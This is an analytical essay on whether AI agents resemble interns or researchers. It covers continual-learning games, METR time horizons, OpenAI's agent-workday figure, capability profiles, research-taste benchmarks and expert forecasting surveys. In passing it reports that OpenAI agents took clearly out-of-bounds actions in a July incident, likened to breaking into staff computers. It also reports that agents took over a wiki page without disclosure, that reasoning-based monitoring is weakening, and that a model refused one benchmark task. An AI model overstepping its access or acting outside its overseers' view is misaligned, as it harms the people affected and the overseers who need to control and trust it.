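AI agents can learn a good deal from saved text. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play 20 new text games with hidden rules, many of them perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not, so a model can't rely on what it read in training. The researchers tested the model Kimi K3 without changing its weights. It scored only 0.3 points higher in its late attempts than in its early ones when they wiped the record after each attempt, but gained 16.9 points when it could read the full record of earlier attempts.

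The researchers also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. Averaged across the games, the best student's highest score was 84.3 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 80.1. This comparison understates the AI's performance, because the best student could be a different person in each game. The top three students averaged 79.1, so Opus 5.5's highest score beat those of all but one or two students. Opus 5.5 also averaged 61.0 over all its attempts, compared with 53.5 for the best student. Companies hire students like these as interns, and most of them mastered the games less well than the model did.

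People still learned differently from agents. After a disappointing attempt, the top three human players set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, which tended to repeat whatever had partly worked. Summaries also caused the sort of trouble Patel described. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent's system turned a single failure into a rule against many untried combinations, including one that would have succeeded. The best way to keep notes seems to depend on the model. Complete records mostly beat methods that condensed experience into lessons when the model was Kimi K3, but two of the condensing methods did better than complete records with Claude Opus 5.

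None of these games lasted more than ten attempts, while Patel wanted an editor who would understand his channel after six months. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to a job. It has 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 professional roles, and each assignment builds on earlier ones. In one series, an engineer maintaining an old processor design compares it with the latest version, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. When agents could see which part of the marking scheme they had failed and try once more, the typical gain was only 5.3 percentage points, and some of that probably came from having a second attempt.

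The low pass rates partly reflect strict marking. Work had to satisfy every item on a checklist, about 27 on average, and an agent that failed one assignment forfeited the rest of the series. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete about 24% of the five-assignment series (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24) and pass about 46% of all assignments, which is close to the real result. The later assignments were harder, so a steady pass rate might mean the agent was learning, or that it reached the later assignments mostly in subjects it was good at.

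Mollick's description of AI as a coworker who forgets everything is therefore out of date, but a narrower version of Patel's complaint still holds. In December 2025 he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would soon release something they called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that matching people might take another five to ten years. He has since become much more optimistic about AI research, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Pachocki's approach probably works best where a company can write down most of what a new worker needs to know, and much of an editor's sense of timing has never been written down.

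### What an intern will become

Employers often accept that supervising an intern will cost more than the work is worth, because they hope to later hire someone who already knows the company. A model doesn't grow into a job this way, but customers who wait can switch to a better model. In the hidden-rule games, Opus 5 averaged 53.8 and its successor averaged 61.0 with the same surrounding software. A company using Opus 5 could have gotten that improvement by changing a setting, without training anyone.

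A trained intern is better at one company's work, and competitors benefit only by hiring that person away, whereas a new model is better for every customer on the same day. The company keeps whatever its agents have saved in notes. The next model can read those much as a new employee reads a predecessor's handover document, but saving notes does not produce a senior researcher, as training an intern can.

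Knowledge of an organisation comes partly from written records and partly from experience. Agents can already search code, messages and old reports faster than any newcomer, and researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in one of its main technical support channels. But an intern can also learn at lunch that a project is unpopular with the person who controls its budget, which an agent with access to every document may never find out.

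### Choosing the work, asking for help and taking the blame

Pachocki distinguishes an intern from a researcher partly by how specific the instructions have to be. In the 2026 interview, he expected that year's systems to carry out a particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect them to handle an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment". He thought larger projects still needed a person to supply an overall vision and recognise which pieces fitted together.

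How much any weakness at asking good questions limits AI depends on the field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that there is very little evidence that current AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes, without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want to understand things and can value a new concept more than a hundred proofs, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method produces a better model.

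Cindy Wu objected on X that somebody has to define "better" before an AI can pursue it, and that defining it is most of the difficulty. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answer is reasonable for training methods whose effects these measures capture, but weaker for alignment, where deciding what to measure is a large part of the research.

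An intern also has to know when to ask for help. Suppose a question takes five minutes of a supervisor's time and a wrong guess wastes four hours of the intern's. If their time is equally valuable, the intern should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above about 2% (5/240). An agent's time may be worth much less, so an agent should sometimes guess where an intern should ask. A supervisor with many agents also can't answer every question. If four agents each ask a question every half-hour, the supervisor gets one every seven and a half minutes on average.

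The available measurements provide little evidence of how well agents judge when to ask for help. OpenAI counts interventions, but a researcher may intervene because the agent asked a sensible question or because it worked overnight on the wrong dataset. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated workplace scenarios, compares agents that explore alone with agents that receive guidance. Because the agents don't request this guidance, the comparison doesn't test whether they know when to ask for it.

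A person who answers for a mistake explains what happened and bears some of the consequences. Agents have an advantage in explaining what happened, because software can log every command they run, while an intern may misremember. An agent's reasons for its actions are harder to establish. Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

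When an AI agent makes a mistake, the consequences fall on other people. A manager can dismiss an intern or refuse a reference, and most interns are careful partly because they know this. A company can switch an agent off or retrain it, but cannot recover its losses from the agent. After the July incident, OpenAI bore the loss by pausing some of its training. Pachocki writes that the agents involved followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds. An intern who knew not to trick the staff would normally understand that breaking into their computers was also forbidden.

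Outsiders also depend on the company to admit what its agents have done. Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. In terms of responsibility, agents are still somewhat like interns, since employers usually answer for interns' mistakes too. Agents differ more from senior researchers, who risk their reputations on each result they publish.

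### Copies, speed, breadth and price

A company has to find a second intern, but it can start another copy of an AI agent, run it for just four minutes, and pay only for the tokens it uses. The copies need no sleep and can work on the same problem from different starting points. Computing power limits them, and OpenAI expects this constraint may become more important as others ease.

Each copy of an AI model works faster than a junior employee and knows more fields. Pachocki said he had seen a model produce ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to reach in a week or two. OpenAI's system needed 88 hours for the Millennium Prize problem. Patel attributes much of AI's success in mathematics to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. A human intern who knows one field well has usually not had time to learn several others.

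The price per token is a poor guide to what a piece of work will cost. In the hidden-rule games, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 and cost more per token, but it cost less overall because it used about 0.56 million tokens per attempt, compared with 0.73 million for Sonnet 5. An hourly wage doesn't show what a task will cost either, but employers have a rough idea of how much an intern gets done in an hour.

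Copies could also share what they learn. Patel suggested in 2025 that if AIs could learn on the job, one system might in effect learn every job in the economy by combining all its copies' experience. Agents can already share notes, so a lesson learned by one copy can reach a million others overnight. Mistaken lessons, such as the rule against untried gem combinations, can spread the same way.

### When numbers make up for skill

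Copies of one model have the same training and tend to fail on the same problems, whereas a million human interns would have had different educations. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of problems on its first try. If it has an independent 5% chance on every problem at each attempt, then with 100 attempts per problem it will solve more than 99% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). But it could also score 5% by having a 50% chance on one tenth of the problems and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem would then solve 10% of the set, and a million would solve no more. Varying the instructions or mixing different models helps only if it gives some copies a chance on the other problems.

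Making many attempts helps most when the results are easy to check, because a mediocre success rate may then be adequate. If a computer can verify a proof, a company can generate 10,000 attempts and throw away 9,999 without anyone reading them. The same is true of a program with a reliable set of tests, or a change to a training method that a small experiment can evaluate.

Choosing a research direction is different because someone has to pick a proposal before knowing how any of them will turn out. If the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution and a judge picks the highest-rated of *N* proposals, the expected quality of the chosen one is *r* × *m*(*N*) standard deviations above the average. Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the proposals' true quality, and *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

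| Number of proposals | Poor judge (*r* = 0.2) | Good judge (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

A good judge with ten proposals does better than a poor judge with a million, even if the million proposals are independent and the judge can read them all. Researchers have begun to test whether models are good judges of research. If models become good judges, having many of them will help here too, but until then extra interns mostly give the supervisor more to read.

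### What an agent-workday measures

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday combines several of these advantages. OpenAI adds up the hours its agents run and counts every eight hours as a workday, so one agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three workdays, as do three agents that each run for eight hours.

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts the 3.1 into 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, barely more than one agent running day and night on each day that a researcher works. For a researcher who works five eight-hour days, this comes to 124 agent-hours a week. If that total includes nights and weekends, each researcher has an average of about three quarters of one agent running at any moment, since a week has 168 hours.

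OpenAI's workday unit measures time worked, much as a timesheet does. Timesheets are a tolerable measure of human work because people in the same job get roughly similar amounts done in an hour, but agents have no such standard output per hour. On GDPval's tasks, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional. At that speed, an agent could make as many attempts in 24.8 hours as a professional could in about 279 working days. OpenAI would count those 24.8 hours as 3.1 workdays, and would count them the same way if the agent had spent them retrying a broken command and produced nothing.

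The figure can even fall when the AI gets better. If a new model does the same work in half the time, its agent-workdays halve. The recent trend still shows changes in use. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, and by mid-August they ran for about three times as many hours as the researchers worked. Researchers rapidly increased how much work they handed over, but the amount of research they got back could have grown by much more or much less.

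To work out how many researchers the agents replace, OpenAI would have to estimate how many more people it would need to maintain its pace without them. Agents do some work that would never have been a person's job, such as watching a training run all night or trying a twelfth variation of an experiment. Some of their work also creates new work for people, who have to review the results and correct the agents. OpenAI's November survey came closer to measuring how many people the agents replace. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the best agents for three months, which implies that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without. On that estimate, the agents supporting each remaining researcher replace about two thirds of a person.

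## Measuring by human time, ability profiles and research speed

An agent-workday measures how long an AI system runs, whereas the research group METR uses the time the same work would take a person. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The hours indicate how difficult a task is, so a system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in fifteen minutes, since agents are typically several times as fast as people on the tasks they complete.

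### Fitting a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the time people take on tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one slow worker. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its quality checks. A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up.

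Each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* the length of a task and *b* the slope, the predicted chance is

P(t) = 1 / [1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t))]

The logarithm is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%.

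Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The curve therefore reaches 80% at 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. Halving 16 hours 2.3 times leaves about 3.2 hours, which is the 80% horizon. The same agent would succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks and 35% of 32-hour tasks.

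The slope matters a good deal to anyone relying on the agent. With a slope of 1.2, another agent with the same 16-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. Real slopes seem to be shallow. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. That gap of three doublings implies a slope of about 0.46. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. For the 16-hour agent in the example, the 99% horizon would be about five minutes.

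A model with a 50% success rate can also be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks were in each group could get much more from GPT-5 than one would expect from a 50% success rate.

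Hours are easier to understand than most benchmark scores, and unlike a career level they can rise gradually. But the same proportional increase in hours can reflect different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so the tenfold increase from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

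### Whose hours

METR's contractors have about five years' relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code can be far quicker. Suppose an engineer needs one hour to fix a bug in a program she wrote, and a contractor needs six because he spends five of them learning the code. An agent that fixes half of such bugs has a six-hour horizon if measured by the contractor's time, but a one-hour horizon if measured by the engineer's.

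The time horizon therefore still depends on the career level of the person AI is compared with. METR's version uses a skilled person in the first days of a job, who is fairly close to an intern.

Contractors' times also vary. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. METR's average also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than it appears from the times of those who succeeded.

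Long tasks are the hardest to time. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled labour, even if all three succeed. When METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The collection also had few long tasks that the best models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the resulting estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

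The time allowed for a task can reverse the result of a comparison between people and AI. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared 61 experts with AI agents built on 2024 models on seven research engineering problems. When both had two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people but gained less from extra time. A job title such as "researcher" doesn't specify how much time a comparison should allow.

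### A working week in tests, two hours at OpenAI

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest estimates, based on a collection with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The working week is presumably the 50% horizon, which would then be about 40 hours.

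OpenAI's figures for its own research seem to contradict this. In October, its agents succeeded unaided on only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If we place the two bands at their geometric midpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw the type of curve METR uses through them, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours. Two points give only a rough curve, but small errors can't explain a result about eighteen times shorter than a working week.

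Part of the gap probably comes from whose hours each organisation uses. OpenAI's bands are estimates of how long real assignments would take a person, and if that person already knows OpenAI's code, they would get more done in an hour than a contractor. If a newcomer would need five times as long, OpenAI's 2.2 hours would be 11 hours by METR's measure, and the gap would shrink from eighteenfold to less than fourfold.

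The tasks also differ. METR's earlier collection consisted of self-contained, well-specified tasks that software could score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole. An agent at OpenAI has to produce something a researcher can use, often from an incomplete request. OpenAI's measure also requires success without intervention, so it presumably understates agents' ability by leaving out cases where a researcher stepped in to save time but the agent would have succeeded anyway. However, researchers mostly delegate what they think an agent can do, which pushes the measure up.

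METR's tests of judgment support the idea that the type of task accounts for much of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) had found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve software tasks that no public model it had evaluated had solved, but chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. The working-week figure therefore applies to work with a checkable result, and a researcher's week usually includes a good deal of other work too.

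### Profiles of ability

A time horizon reduces a system's ability in one field to a single length of time, but other researchers have tried to describe several abilities separately. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, which rate an AI system by its performance and its generality. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The level below Competent, "Emerging", is for systems about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. The researchers rated narrow and general systems separately, placing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at Superhuman in its narrow field and ChatGPT at Emerging as a general system.

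The scheme made an important correction to discussions at the time by separating how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. It also treats autonomy separately, so a system can perform at expert level and still serve as a tool. But it gives a general system one level for a wide range of tasks, which hides how uneven the system's abilities are, and its percentiles depend on who counts as a skilled adult.

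The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, from 2025, rate AI on nine scales rather than giving it a single level: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from level 1 to level 5, where AI matches the full range of the human ability. The OECD placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Those ratings are out of date, but policymakers can still see from the scales that progress in language need not mean progress in handling objects. The scales don't specify what a system needs in order to do a particular job.

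Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to make that connection in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare their method to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of her jumps is of little use without the heights of the bars, but if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

To find the heights of the bars, they had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark questions, from 0 to 5, for how much of each ability a question demands. A statistical model then inferred a system's abilities from its right and wrong answers. It predicts success when the system's abilities exceed the demands, and gives extra weight to the ability that falls furthest short. The researchers started with 18 abilities and merged most of them into eight dimensions:

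| Dimension | Average level of six AI systems |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 4.1 |
| Language | 4.0 |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory (memory of events) | 3.2 |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning (about causes and the uses of objects) | 1.2 |
| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 0.3 |

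The six systems, from Google and OpenAI, had profiles of similar shape, with scores varying more between dimensions than between systems. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best scored 2.37. If other systems share this shape, employers can expect similar weaknesses whichever supplier they choose. But five of the six were smaller, cheaper models, and the researchers tested the systems on text, without the tools and saved notes that agents use at work. The researchers have not yet measured people on the same scales, so it is unclear how far an intern's profile would differ.

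For the other half of the comparison, 410 workers in six fields chose their five most important work activities. For each activity, they imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. The researchers used those points as weights to average each system's ability scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport. Workers wanted knowledge, planning, memory and language for almost everything, so the order of the systems barely changed between activities, and the detailed profiles added little to a single overall ranking for choosing between the six systems.

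The points also record how important an ability is, but not how much of it the work requires. Suppose a duty depends equally on language and planning and requires level 3 in both. One system has level 4 in language and level 2 in planning, and another has level 3 in both. Both average 3, so they look equally suitable, but the first falls short in planning. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend using the scores to choose systems for a trial, much as people who pass an aptitude test still need a probationary period.

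Two of the original abilities had to be dropped because the language models' ratings disagreed too much: attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). A supervisor would want both from an intern. The method can describe only abilities that someone has found a way to rate, while a job title at least reminds readers of the others.

### Measuring research judgment

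A more direct approach is to measure research itself. Epoch AI's six phases of research, which OpenAI used to sort its agents' work, help show which part of research a test covers. Most tests of AI in research have focused on building code and running experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure design and analysis, which it groups under the term "experimental research taste".

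In TasteVal, the AI system being tested describes an experiment in words, and another AI agent, the same one in every run, carries it out on a single H100 processor. The system then reads the report and decides what to try next, without touching the code itself. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Human experts worked under the same conditions and with the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

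The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needs all 40 hours to reach a result that the AI reaches in 20, the AI has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but the figure hardly changes when all scores exclude that task.

Jaffe and Sherburn set a demanding human baseline. They recruited 24 experts with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and assigned at least two to each task. They compared Opus 5.5's average over repeated runs with the best expert attempt on each task, so its lead over an average expert would have been larger. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for one by Opus 5.5. On this part of a researcher's job, Opus 5.5 performs well above the level of an intern.

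Some of the advantage may depend on how clearly the tasks define success. On versions of four tasks that left out the scoring method, the multiplier of the earlier Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts, who had not attempted these harder versions, might have done worse on them too. Still, Jaffe and Sherburn point out that researchers usually have to build their own measure of progress.

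The transcripts also showed that Claude Fable 5.1 was weak at judging results, as it rarely repeated an experiment to check them. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. None of the 540 AI solutions that the researchers classified contained an invented component, and most combined or adjusted published methods. But none of the experts' solutions contained one either, so the lack of invention reflects the limits of the test at least as much as those of the AI.

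TasteVal gives each system its problem, so it does not cover deciding what to work on. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to that by testing judgments about which research proposals are best. It consists of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and its answers are the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. A model could reach that figure by learning which proposals researchers like, whether or not those proposals would have worked. A model with better judgment than the researchers might even score lower. TasteVal avoids this problem because it runs the experiments.

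### Measuring the speed of research

Good experiments don't guarantee faster research at a company, since something else may slow the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of a direct measure of speed. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster, using eight hours of their own working time. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure measures what people gain from a newer model on one task, and the trial didn't measure how much either group would have achieved without a model.

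The obvious evidence for a whole company is what it produces. OpenAI organised its November report into the inputs, process and outputs of research. The outputs it lists include lines of code changed, experiments and scores on a capability index. Code and experiments are only steps towards a better model, so the index is the closest of these measures to the result that matters.

METR used a similar index, with much wider access, to investigate Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two and AI caused more than half of the extra unit, AI alone has made research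 at least 1.5 times as fast.

This measure covers every phase of research at once, including the bottlenecks that tests of single tasks miss, but it also reflects anything else that changed the pace of research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Outsiders can do little to separate the causes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

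Saying that capabilities advance "twice as fast" also requires a scale with equal units, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists. A degree Celsius is always the same size, but a point on a benchmark or index may be a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. In TasteVal, two correct measurements from the same experiments give very different pictures of how fast AI is improving at research. The best models' advantage measured by compute has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, much faster than before. Their advantage measured by the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

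### Where people still set the scale

Most of these alternatives still involve a comparison with people. The Levels of AGI and the OECD indicators define their upper levels by what people can do, and Prunty and colleagues rely on workers to say which abilities matter. METR needs to know how long people take to do the work, and TasteVal's figure of 2.3 depends on experts. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest to avoiding this, because it compares the company with its own past.

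People affect the levels in these measurements much more than the trends. If every one of METR's contractors had taken twice as long, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though it could change more if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors. The choice of tasks had a larger effect, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its task collection in January. Jaffe and Sherburn are also more confident in their trend than in any one model's multiplier.

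A job title describes only a system's level of ability, which is the part of these measurements that the choice of people affects most. Employers still need to know the level, because a trend doesn't show whether today's system is good enough to take over a piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it sets for employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index.

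## Job roles in forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress often predict when machines will be able to do a particular job, or all jobs. The date depends heavily on how they describe that event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date was 2116.

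### Every task and every occupation

The 2047 date is for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2116 date is for "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

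The gap is not peculiar to 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors* also gives the results of two earlier surveys:

| Survey | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which presents the 2016 survey, describes the two questions as "logically similar". If machines can do everything a surgeon does more cheaply, including reassuring the patient and deciding when to stop operating, then no part of the job still needs a surgeon. Fitting a job's tasks together is itself a task, so machines that can do every task can do the whole job. If anything, full automation should come slightly earlier, since its definition requires only that somebody could build the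 machines.

The chance of full automation by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of high-level machine intelligence by that year. The answers to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) break this rule. They give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation doesn't reach 50% until decades later. No participant had to contradict themselves to produce this result, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different groups. It divided the participants at random, so the gap probably comes from the questions rather than the people.

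### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people asked about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. That allowance would have to be large. If they would otherwise have put the chance of full automation by 2116 at 80%, lowering it to 50% would mean believing there was a 37.5% chance of a disaster that prevented it (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

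The order of the questions may also matter. Before respondents were asked about full automation, they estimated automation dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just thought about a very hard case. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56).

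Another result from the survey suggests that people give later dates when a question names something difficult, even if it isn't a job. Respondents gave a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. That is three years later than the survey's date for AI being able to do every task, which would include solving such a problem. But the two dates come from different groups of respondents, so the difference could be noise. It is also far smaller than the 69-year gap between the dates for all tasks and all jobs.

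Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because AI researchers do hardly any physical work and respondents still expected that job to last beyond the date when machines could do every task. Alternatively, respondents may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction not to do so in the question about occupations. That seems plausible, since most people have seen a job continue to exist after a machine could do much of it, but the survey did not test it.

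### The respondents' own job

The 2022 survey by AI Impacts asked in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that an AI researcher's job would be "fully automatable", and the 2023 survey repeated the question. In a chart in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025), AI researcher comes after the other three occupations and before full automation, so its 50% date falls between 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts notes that this date was a quarter of a century earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI researcher was also the only one of the four occupations whose date had moved earlier since 2016.

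The survey also asked when AI could do a large part of an AI researcher's work: take a one-sentence research question, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference, without further human input. Respondents gave this a 50% chance within 19 years, or by about 2042. They expected AI to reach this point some years before it could replace AI researchers. That order is reasonable, because a researcher also has to find the question. But finding questions is also a task, so it is hard to defend a forecast that puts the job later than every task.

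The question about AI researchers was also the one people skipped most often. In the version that gave a probability and asked for a year, 90.3% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% across the survey. The other version gave a year and asked for a probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away when people were asked for a year and 34 years away when they were asked for a probability. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

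All of these answers date from 2023, and the later journal article adds no newer ones. Some have already proved much too cautious. OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, about 24 years before the survey's 50% date. The survey is now more useful as evidence of how wording affects forecasts than as a guide to timing.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

In April 2025, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. The scenario uses jobs as stages in this process. An early stage is the superhuman coder, a system that can do the coding of the best human engineers in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The definition includes speed, cost and copies because the scenario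 is about the pace of research. A single system as good as the best engineer would be like one more hire, while thousands of fast copies could remove coding as a bottleneck.

The group's later models define their milestones by what a company would prefer to give up:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
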